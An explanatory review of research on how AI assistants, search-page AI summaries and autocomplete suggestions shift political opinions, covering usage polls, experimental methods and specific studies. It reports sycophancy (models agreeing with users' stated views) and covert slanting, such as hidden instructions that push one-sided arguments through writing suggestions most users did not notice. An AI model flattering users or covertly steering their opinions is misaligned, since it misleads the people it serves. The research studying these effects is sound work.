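# How AI-generated text changes political opinion, and how that influence is measured and audited

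## AI assistants as a source of political information, and how a change of opinion is measured

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, is a program that answers questions and writes text in conversation with its user. People ask assistants to summarise the news, explain a tax proposal, check a politician's claim or draft a letter to a representative, and so they read a good deal of AI-generated political text. Researchers study whether that text changes political attitudes, meaning people's evaluations of a policy, a candidate or an issue. They also study whether the text leans toward one side, and how somebody outside the company that makes the assistant could find out. Whether a reply is slanted doesn't settle whether it changes attitudes, since a slanted reply may have no effect and even a perfectly accurate one may affect many people.

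### How a political tilt gets into the text

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes an AI assistant from the language model inside it. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. The assistant is the product a person talks to. It combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider, which the user usually does not see), filters and often a search tool. A political tilt can enter through any of these parts, or earlier, while the developer is training the model.

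A language model is first trained on a very large collection of text. It repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve the predictions. Opinions that are common in the text can become likely outputs. Metaxa and Engler (2026) cite evidence in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that training data significantly affects a model's political responses.

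At this stage the model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. In Timoneda's example, a model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" is likely to continue with another question, about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore add post-training. They first train the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. Surprisingly few pairs are enough, about 13,000 in one project and only 1,000 in another. The model then generates four to nine answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then train the language model further to produce answers that would rank highly.

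Training an AI assistant involves political judgments, even if nobody intends it to. Someone has to decide what the best answer to a question about abortion is, including whether the question has a right answer, whose views deserve a hearing, and how to treat a user who is plainly on one side. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that cover such matters, and human raters apply them along with their own judgment when they rank a model's answers. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so a model trained on their rankings tends to agree with whatever views a user has shown. Researchers call this sycophancy.

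Providers add more layers after training. A system prompt can tell the model how to handle political questions, a classifier can block a request before the model processes it, and a filter can change an answer before the user sees it. If the assistant searches the web, its answer also depends on the pages it retrieves, so it can change from one day to the next even if the model stays the same. The user's own words also affect the answer. Metaxa and Engler point out that many assistants now store details about a person across conversations. The language of the question matters too. In research that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Developers disclose only some of this information, so a person who sees a biased answer usually cannot tell which layer caused the bias.

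Political bias in a model's answers can be latent or prompted. Latent bias is a tilt that no user asked for, such as one left by the training text or the raters' preferences. Prompted bias is a tilt that someone instructed the model to produce, as when a campaign tells it to argue for a candidate. An experiment with prompted bias measures how much a model can change opinion when someone deliberately biases it. It is weak evidence of how ordinary answers affect ordinary users, because any tilt in those answers is probably weaker and nobody is trying to change the user's opinion.

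### How many people ask

In a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 49 percent said they use AI assistants, which pollsters usually call chatbots (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Far fewer use them for news, and the share depends on how the question is worded. Pew asked the chatbot users in that survey, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?", and those who said yes to getting news made up 13 percent of all adults. In August, Pew asked a different sample how often they get news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15 percent said often or sometimes, 20 percent said rarely, and 65 percent said never.

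In the same year, Pew found that 13 percent of respondents got news from AI assistants when it asked a yes-or-no question, and 35 percent did so at least rarely when it asked how often. Growth explains little of the gap, since 25 percent already chose an answer other than "never" when Pew asked about frequency in 2025. Presumably some people who would answer no to a yes-or-no question choose "rarely" when it is offered.

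Other American polls fit this pattern, with higher figures for any use of AI than for regular or heavy use. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent had used AI for news at least occasionally. Gallup found in May that 7 percent rely on AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" for news and information, while 57 percent do not use them for news at all, according to Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 adults, 11 percent said they get information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day.

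Polls disagree more sharply on the narrower subjects of politics and elections. In March, 56 percent of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) chose the answer "I never use chatbots to inform myself about politics". That would leave 44 percent who do, most often to check something they had seen or heard (24 percent) or to learn about a current issue (23 percent). The 44 percent may well be inflated, because the question asked people why they use chatbots this way. The wording presupposed that they do, and only one answer let them say otherwise.

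Forecasts of election use differed even more. In a February poll cited by Metaxa and Engler, 39 percent of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that when the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters a similar question in May, the figure was 15 percent. The best check on both forecasts is what people said they were doing as the November midterms approached. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked an assistant to research their ballot and even to help decide their vote, but such voters were a small minority. In mid-October, 8 percent of 5,273 adults surveyed by Pew said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They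 Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Pew recruits its panel at random and the margin of error was 1.5 points, so this figure deserves more weight than the forecasts.

According to a local news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of the 8 percent who used chatbots for this looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked the accuracy of things they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The last group is about 3 percent of American adults.

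Many more people encounter AI text without going to a chatbot, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and that the share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45 to 59 percent in a year. When AP-NORC asked where people "generally go first to check" news about the midterms, 37 percent named an internet search and 4 percent a chatbot. Nobody seems to know what share of political searches produces a summary, and Google switches the feature off for some queries about breaking news. Even so, search is probably a much larger channel than chatbots.

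Results outside the United States are similar. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call AI their main source. The growth came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe; Press Gazette, a British trade publication, notes that the same data show no rise in the UK or the US. In the week before the UK's 2024 general election, 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for election information, according to Metaxa and Engler.

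### From a text to a changed opinion

For a text to change a person's opinion, someone must produce it, it must reach the person, and the person must pay attention to it and accept at least some of it. Assistants have made producing text almost effortless, which is why so much of the worry centres on them, but they have not done the same for the other steps. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

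The small share of adults who consult assistants about politics limits how far assistants can shift average opinion. If assistants moved the 8 percent of adults who consulted them about the midterms by 5 points on a 100-point attitude scale, and nobody else moved, the average over all adults would shift by 0.4 points. That could still matter in a close race, especially if the people who moved were undecided, but in the Change Research poll undecided voters were less likely than others to expect to use a chatbot (9 percent).

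Acceptance is harder to measure with polls. Only 7 percent of Americans in the AP-NORC survey trust chatbots a great deal or quite a bit for information about the government, the lowest share for any source listed. But the relevant group is people who use chatbots, and they are more trusting. Across the Reuters Institute's markets, 44 percent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. A person can also distrust a source in general and still find a particular argument from it convincing.

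In Simon's account, persuasion changes minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. An accurate argument for a carbon tax is clearly persuasion and an invented statistic is clearly manipulation, but other cases are harder to classify. An assistant might state five true facts in favour of a policy and leave out the five against it, so the reader can't inspect the missing reasons. Or it might follow hidden instructions to insert political arguments into a conversation about recipes, so the reader sees the arguments but not their purpose.

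Survey scales do not distinguish persuasion from manipulation, because a five-point shift caused by a lie looks the same as one caused by a sound argument. What researchers call a persuasion effect can therefore include manipulation. To tell the two apart, experimenters have to check separately whether the text is true and balanced.

### How an experiment measures the change

Comparing people who use assistants for politics with people who don't fails to measure the assistants' influence, because the two groups differ to begin with. In the Reuters Institute data, 19 percent of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those who are not very interested. Use is also higher on the far left and the far right. If users hold stronger views than non-users, the assistant may therefore not be the cause.

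A randomised experiment gets around this by letting chance decide who reads what. The researcher recruits, say, 1,000 people, and a computer sends half of them to the AI text (the treated group) and the other half to a comparison (the control group). Each person has, in principle, two possible attitudes at the end of the study: the one they would hold after the text and the one they would hold after the comparison. Nobody can observe both in the same person. But because chance alone formed the groups, they resemble each other on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so the control group stands in for what the treated group would have thought otherwise. The persuasion effect is then a subtraction:

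persuasion effect = mean attitude of the treated group − mean attitude of the control group

Suppose participants rate a policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). If the control group averages 50 and the treated group averages 55, the effect is 5 scale points. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are, makes studies with different scales comparable. If the SD is 25, the effect is 0.2 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.3 points is also 0.2 SD.

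Percentage points are another unit, used when the outcome is a share of people, such as the share who support the policy. If the scores in the invented example follow a bell curve, 50 percent of the control group and about 58 percent of the treated group score above the midpoint, a difference of 8 percentage points. If the researcher counts only strong supporters, those who score above 75, the shares are about 16 and 21 percent, a difference of 5 percentage points. The same shift of 5 scale points can therefore be reported as 8 percentage points or 5, depending on the cutoff the researcher chooses. The average also doesn't show who moved, because everyone may have shifted by 5 scale points, or a tenth of the group by 50 and the rest not at all.

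Any such estimate includes some random error. With 500 people per group and an SD of 25, the margin of error on the 5-point effect is about 3 points either way. Measuring people's attitudes before they read the text as well as after greatly reduces this margin, because most of the spread comes from differences that already existed. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the margin to just under 2 points, as much as nearly tripling the number of participants would. The drawback is that an opening question about immigration reveals what the study is about and may tempt people to stick to their first answer.

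Researchers can also mistake chance results for real effects when they analyze their data. A researcher who tests twenty attitudes at the usual 5 percent significance threshold should expect about one statistically significant result even if the text had no effect. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file a dated plan, before they collect the data, that states which outcomes they will test and how. Readers can then check whether the published result comes from a planned test.

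The measured effect depends on what the control group did. If its members read nothing, the effect includes any change that comes from spending time on the topic in any form. If they chatted with the same assistant about something unrelated, the comparison removes the effect of chatting itself and leaves the effect of the political content. If they read a human-written argument for the same position, the comparison measures only how much more the AI text changes opinions, which may be zero even when both texts are persuasive. Some studies have no neutral group and compare a left-leaning text with a right-leaning one. If each moves people 5 points in its own direction, the reported gap is 10 points.

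In a British study that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people argued with 19 language models about politics, and their attitudes ended up around 10 points away from the control group's on a 0–100 scale. The conversations were also 41 to 52 percent more effective than a single static message, depending on the model, so a static message achieved roughly two thirds of what a conversation did. Both comparisons are fair, but readers who see only the first will credit the conversation with much of the effect that a static message could have had.

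Random assignment leaves several problems unsolved. Someone who is asked about immigration just after debating it with a chatbot can guess what result the researcher hopes for, and some people answer accordingly. The control group gets no such hint, so subtracting its results from the treated group's does not remove the error. Experimenters try to hide the key question among others or to ask it later, in what looks like a separate survey.

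Drop-out can make a text seem persuasive when it has no effect. Suppose the text in the invented example has no influence, so that both groups would average 50 if everyone stayed. Fifty of the 500 treated people, who average 20 on the scale, find the argument so irritating that they close the window. The remaining 450 average 53.3, and the researcher reports an effect of more than 3 points that is entirely due to who left. Careful researchers therefore report how many people dropped out of each group and try to get final answers even from those who quit the conversation.

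Experiments that recruit online can also collect answers from fake respondents, which *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists among the reasons polling has become harder. Bots that click at random in both groups would shrink the measured effect, while bots that read the text and answer as if persuaded could enlarge it.

The measured effect also depends on when people are surveyed. Minutes after reading the text, they still have its arguments fresh in mind, and their opinions can later move back toward what they were before. Researchers can measure how much of the effect lasts only by surveying people again weeks later, and those who return may not be typical of those who started.

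Finally, as Simon notes, the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from studies that pay people to sit down with a chatbot. Payment ensures that participants see the text and read it, whereas political texts in ordinary life usually go unseen or unread. The measured effect therefore describes people who read to the end. An experimenter can instead offer the text and let people ignore it, but must then correct the estimate statistically for those who never looked.

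## Summaries and factual answers

A summary can consist entirely of true statements and still favour one side, because its writer has to leave out most of the material. Suppose a city of 400,000 workers raises its minimum wage, and a long report finds that 40,000 people got a raise, 2,000 jobs disappeared and prices barely changed. A summary that omits the lost jobs is accurate but one-sided. A summary that includes all three findings can still favour one side by opening with the lost jobs, or by spending three sentences on them and half a sentence on the raises. Wording matters too, since "2,000 jobs destroyed" and "employment down 0.5 percent" describe the same loss. Placement also matters, because people will read a summary at the top of a search page even if they never open the report.

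Language models sometimes change a text's tone or emphasis when summarising it, without being asked to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN, and used another model to classify each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model that wrote the summary. Most of these changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions, and fewer than 1 percent of summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse. The researchers also compared each summary with the opening, middle and final thirds of its interview. Between 4 and 6 percent of summaries were noticeably more similar to the opening third than to the middle.

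These numbers probably overstate the problem for current assistants. The models tested, including GPT-3.5, were small or old, and some of the changed labels must be classifier errors. A change of tone is also not the same as a political slant.

### Historical summaries compared with Wikipedia

The most direct test of whether an accurate summary changes opinion comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They recruited 1,912 Americans, roughly representative of the population, to read about two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the Third World Liberation Front protests, which a coalition of student groups began in 1968 and which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

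Each person read both texts in one of four versions, chosen at random. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and gave it no political instructions. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a list of political survey questions with liberal or conservative answers, so that it would write from that point of view. The default version therefore tests latent bias, and the other two test prompted bias.

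After reading each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
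| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small (the averages are rounded, which is why 3.67 and 3.47 appear to differ by only 0.20). A shift of 0.10 is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a single step on the scale while nobody else moves. Shu and colleagues' description of the default effect as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one holds only because 3.47 and 3.57 fall on either side of 3.5.

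The liberal text moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative text moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no clear effect on liberals or moderates. The default text had a detectable effect in the sample as a whole, but not within any of the three groups.

The samples may have been too small. Each text had roughly 480 readers, so a single ideological group might have had 160, which is too few to reliably detect a difference of 0.1. The original difference could also have come from chance in the random assignment. If slightly more liberals happened to get the default text, its readers would have given more liberal answers whatever they read, and comparing liberals only with other liberals would remove the difference. The researchers ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, and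 found moderate support for no effect within each group. That counts somewhat against the first explanation. Comparing each reader's opinions before and after reading would have helped, but the analysis uses only opinions given afterwards. The evidence that latent bias moved these readers is therefore considerably weaker than the evidence that the liberal instructions did.

Using Wikipedia as the baseline also limits what the result means. Every group read about the events, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's default text moved readers to the left or Wikipedia's moved them to the right. In *Generating the Past*, an earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) write that they don't consider any source unbiased, including Wikipedia. They chose it because people who look up a historical event often end up there. The experiment therefore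 estimates the effect of switching from Wikipedia to a chatbot, but doesn't show which of the two is closer to neutral.

Both events were also left-wing protest movements. Shu and colleagues checked other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, and found that GPT-4o's default summaries still tended to have a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian. The framing apparently extends beyond Seattle and the student protests, but its effect on readers may not, since the study tested that effect for only two events and one model.

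### AI summaries in search results

Far more people see AI summaries in search results than ask a chatbot about politics. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 American adults saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For each topic, the page listed the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o wrote from those results. The researchers told the model to cover only the benefits or only the harms, and placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. A control group of 396 people saw the results alone.

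The summaries contained only information already on the page, so any effect had to come from selection, emphasis and repetition. Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales such as bad to good. Compared with the control group, those who saw a benefit summary rated it 0.38 points higher (0.25 SD), and those who saw a harm summary rated it 0.40 points lower (0.27 SD).

The summaries had weaker and less consistent effects on what people planned to do and on the policies they supported. Harm summaries shifted intentions (to drink raw milk, for example) by 0.21 SD and policy support by 0.23 SD. Benefit summaries shifted them by 0.09 and 0.04 SD, and neither shift was statistically significant. So people who read about the benefits of raw milk thought better of it, but they weren't clearly more willing to drink it or to oppose restrictions on its sale. The difference between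 the two kinds of summary was also not significant, so it may be due to chance and doesn't show that warnings persuade better than praise.

Placement had a small effect on ratings and no detectable effect on intentions or policy support. A harm summary at the top of the page lowered ratings by 0.17 SD more than the same summary in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.10 SD and not significant. Benefit summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. However, Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after showing the page, so the page may have affected those answers.

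The main reason not to apply these numbers to real search engines is that the researchers chose which side the summaries took. As in experiments with biased autocomplete, the result shows what a deliberately slanted tool could do. A search engine that summarised a page with four results on each side would presumably mention both, and a balanced summary probably wouldn't move ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation. The topics were also health questions, such as artificial sweeteners. Opinions about abortion or immigration are probably harder to change with 100 words, because they are more often tied to political identity. Some of the material contained false claims, which the researchers corrected after the experiment for the participants who had seen them.

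### Summaries and rewrites that reduce bias

Summarising can also remove slant. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features of the web browsers Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet in February and March 2026. They had each browser summarise 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five each on the left, centre and right, which produced 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, then rated the slant of every article and summary from very left to very right.

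On average across the browsers, 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, so roughly seven in ten slanted articles kept their slant. Of the neutral articles, 95 percent got a neutral summary. Some of the apparent improvement is surely rating error, since GPT-5.2's ratings matched a human annotator's on only 80 percent of a small sample. But random errors should produce about as many shifts away from neutral as toward it. In the average browser, about 1,650 slanted articles got a less slanted summary and only about 440 neutral ones got a slanted summary, so most of the reduction is probably real.

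The browsers treated the two parties differently. They gave a more neutral summary to 41 percent of articles that favoured Republicans but only 23 percent of those that were hostile to them. For Democrats the figures were almost equal, at 35 and 33 percent. Edge was the most lopsided, reducing the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. These differences may reflect bias against Republicans, but Xia and colleagues read through a sample and suggest that the articles may simply express support and hostility in different ways, making one easier to remove than the other. The study also included five times as many anti-Republican articles as pro-Republican ones, so in absolute numbers the browsers neutralised more anti-Republican articles (about 950) than pro-Republican ones (about 340).

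The summaries were mostly faithful. The original article supported 83 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 15 percent or so contained information that the article neither supported nor contradicted, often true background. Edge did best, with 88 percent of sentences supported, and Chrome worst, with 77 percent. Accuracy hardly varied with the politics of the outlet, but Xia and colleagues had to drop Breitbart and ZeroHedge because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. A reader who relies on summaries would miss those outlets altogether, and comparing articles with their summaries cannot detect this kind of selection.

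Xia and colleagues measured text, but readers may not notice when a text becomes more neutral. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this with ten opinion headlines, each with a line of description, from the liberal channel MSNBC. In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini model replaced emotional words with milder ones, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism" of it. The researchers showed 176 conservatives a random mix of original and softened headlines. The softened ones did no better on any measure. Readers found them about as biased, trustworthy and complete as the originals, and were no more open to the argument. A separate group of conservatives saw both versions side by side, which ordinary readers don't, and rated the softened ones as less biased by about 4 points out of 100.

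The second experiment allowed the model to rephrase whole sentences. One original headline called the new policy "a license to discriminate". The new version described it as a policy that critics "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the description added that it aimed to simplify hiring regulations. This time the 176 conservatives rated the new versions 0.34 points less biased, 0.37 points more trustworthy and 0.15 points more complete on seven-point scales. The 172 liberals did not mind the changes and also trusted the new versions slightly more.

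It's debatable whether this counts as removing bias. Feroz and Kunst had asked the model for "a conservative communication style", so it was adapting the headlines to an audience. When other conservatives compared the pairs, they said a factual claim had changed in 38 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for the word swaps. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from different content. The experiment measured whether people trusted the headlines but did not test whether their views on civil rights changed.

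Feroz and Kunst then used six OpenAI models to simulate the participants, giving each simulated reader the age, race, gender and attitudes of a real one. All six predicted that the word swaps would work on every measure, but the swaps had no effect on real readers. For the second experiment, the models correctly predicted the general direction of the effects but exaggerated the effect on perceived bias. Among conservatives, o3-mini's simulated readers rated the rewritten headlines 0.96 points less biased, nearly three times the real effect. Three models also wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals, and all six wrongly predicted that the strongest partisans would respond most. A company that asks a model whether its own rewriting will win over sceptical readers will probably get an overly optimistic answer.

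### What people learn from an assistant

People who consult an assistant about politics often want facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they come away better informed. The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They randomly assigned participants to use either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Before and after, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics, so the two they had not researched served as a comparison.

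Researching a topic made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, about equally with either tool. The estimated benefit was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and using a chatbot added an estimated 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. That interval extends past both ends of the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible, so a small difference in either direction remains possible. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found similar results in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google.

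Luettgau and colleagues also measured political opinions. After doing their research, chatbot users agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, and search engine users shifted in the same direction by almost the same amount. Without the search group, the researchers could easily have blamed the chatbot for a leftward shift that came from reading about the topics in any form. This is also a reason to be cautious about comparisons with a single human-written text, such as a Wikipedia article.

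In a second experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction changed what people learned. That seems hard to reconcile with the studies in which chatbots shift opinions by several points. The random choice of side may be one reason. If the model pushed half of its users toward a true statement and half away from it, the two effects would tend to cancel out in the average.

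AI summaries may help readers recall simple facts better than human-written text does. In Karell and colleagues' experiments, people who read ChatGPT's account of the Seattle strike or the student protests answered more factual questions correctly than people who read a blog post by experts or the Wikipedia text. The difference was 0.48 SD both times, much larger than any of the effects on opinion. Telling readers that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. Readers of the slanted AI versions also scored higher than Wikipedia readers, and readers of the conservative version scored slightly higher than readers of the other two AI texts.

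The way these comparisons were run weakens the finding somewhat. For the comparison with the blog post, the researchers gave ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and asked it to cover them, which is a large advantage. They avoided this in the comparison with Wikipedia by writing the questions afterwards, from facts that all the texts contained. But participants took the quiz straight after reading, and it had only three questions per event. Karell and colleagues suspect that the AI texts did well because they were easier to read, with shorter sentences. If so, readers may remember the facts from a clear but slanted summary very well and also pick up its slant.

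### Repeated use, live products and people's own questions

In almost all of these experiments, people read something once and answered questions within minutes, which can't establish how reading AI summaries every day for a year affects opinion. Many small shifts in the same direction might accumulate, or each might fade by the next morning or be counteracted by other sources.

The only follow-up suggests that the benefits, at least, fade quickly. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions from California's official voter guide, and tested it on 1,463 people in the weeks before the November 2024 election. Participants learned about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half used the chatbot and half used the guide itself. While they still had access to these tools, chatbot users were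 18 percent more accurate than guide users on questions that required reading deep into the guide, but no better on basic ones. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, without either tool, the two groups did equally well.

Neither study measured how live products affect readers' opinions. Xia and colleagues tested real browsers without readers, and Shu and Xu gave readers texts prepared in advance. Auditors also have to track how real assistants' answers vary before anyone can say what a typical user sees. A better experiment would hide AI summaries in the browsers of a random half of volunteers for a few months, then compare the two halves' opinions.

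People also choose their own questions, which often aren't about the issues researchers pick. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of what users wrote to assistants on political subjects. Much of this was practical help with public institutions, on matters such as taxes, courts and state services. An answer about how to appeal a tax bill is unlikely to change anyone's ideology, although it could affect their opinion of the tax office. When people do ask about a controversy, they may phrase the question to suit what they already believe, and a sycophantic assistant will tend to agree.

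Ash and colleagues came closest to testing people's own questions. Before giving out the chatbot or the guide, they asked each voter to write down up to three questions whose answers would help them decide. When participants could later look into an aspect of the measure they cared about, those with the chatbot spent 80 percent longer doing so. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether participants voted yes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

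## Writing suggestions that shift the writer's opinion

Email programs and word processors now offer to finish users' sentences, so AI text can end up in what people write as well as in what they read. Suppose someone writing a post about the death penalty pauses, and grey text appears after the cursor, completing the sentence with an argument against executions. The writer can press tab to accept the words, edit them, or ignore them and keep typing. This happens several times in a few minutes. In experiments that follow this pattern, people who wrote with suggestions then gave survey answers on the issue that were closer to the position in the suggestions than the answers of people who wrote without them.

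### The original experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. For one group, a hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good; for the other, why it is bad. The model still tended to continue the writer's argument when it opposed the assigned side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges found that 86 percent of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side.

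On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help, and about one in four accepted no suggestions. Even so, people with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People who wrote quickly leaned further toward the assistant's position, but those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned that way.

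In the survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The positive assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 SD, and the critical assistant shifted it by 0.19 SD in the opposite direction. These effects are slightly smaller than those of the one-sided search summaries on ratings of raw milk and similar topics.

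The experiment had two main weaknesses. The researchers didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand. The control group also saw no arguments, so reading a one-sided leaflet might have caused the same shift.

### A comparison with simply reading the arguments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. The survey afterwards hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

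Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who used an AI autocomplete assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. A list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example: a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People given the assistant shifted from their earlier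 opinions toward its side, while the control group did not.

About 30 percent of the assistant's users in the first experiment accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may differ from the control group in other ways. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who ignored it probably started out further from its position than average, and comparing them with the control group would understate how far they moved.

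The researchers measured only short-term effects, as in most of the summary experiments. They also told the assistant which side to take, as in 2023.

### Why warnings did not help

Few participants noticed the bias. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, 10 percent of people who agreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed.

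Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to reduce the shift. In the second experiment, they told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A small benefit could have gone undetected, because the 1,097 people were divided among a control group, an unwarned group and two warned groups, with only about 275 in each if the groups were equal.

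*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. They mostly checked whether they agreed with a suggestion, or at least didn't disagree, and accepted it if so. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

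A warning probably does little for someone like this. It tells them to watch for claims they disagree with, which they already do, but not which arguments the assistant left out. If the warning comes after the essay is finished, the writer has already put the arguments into their own words and may consider them sound wherever they came from.

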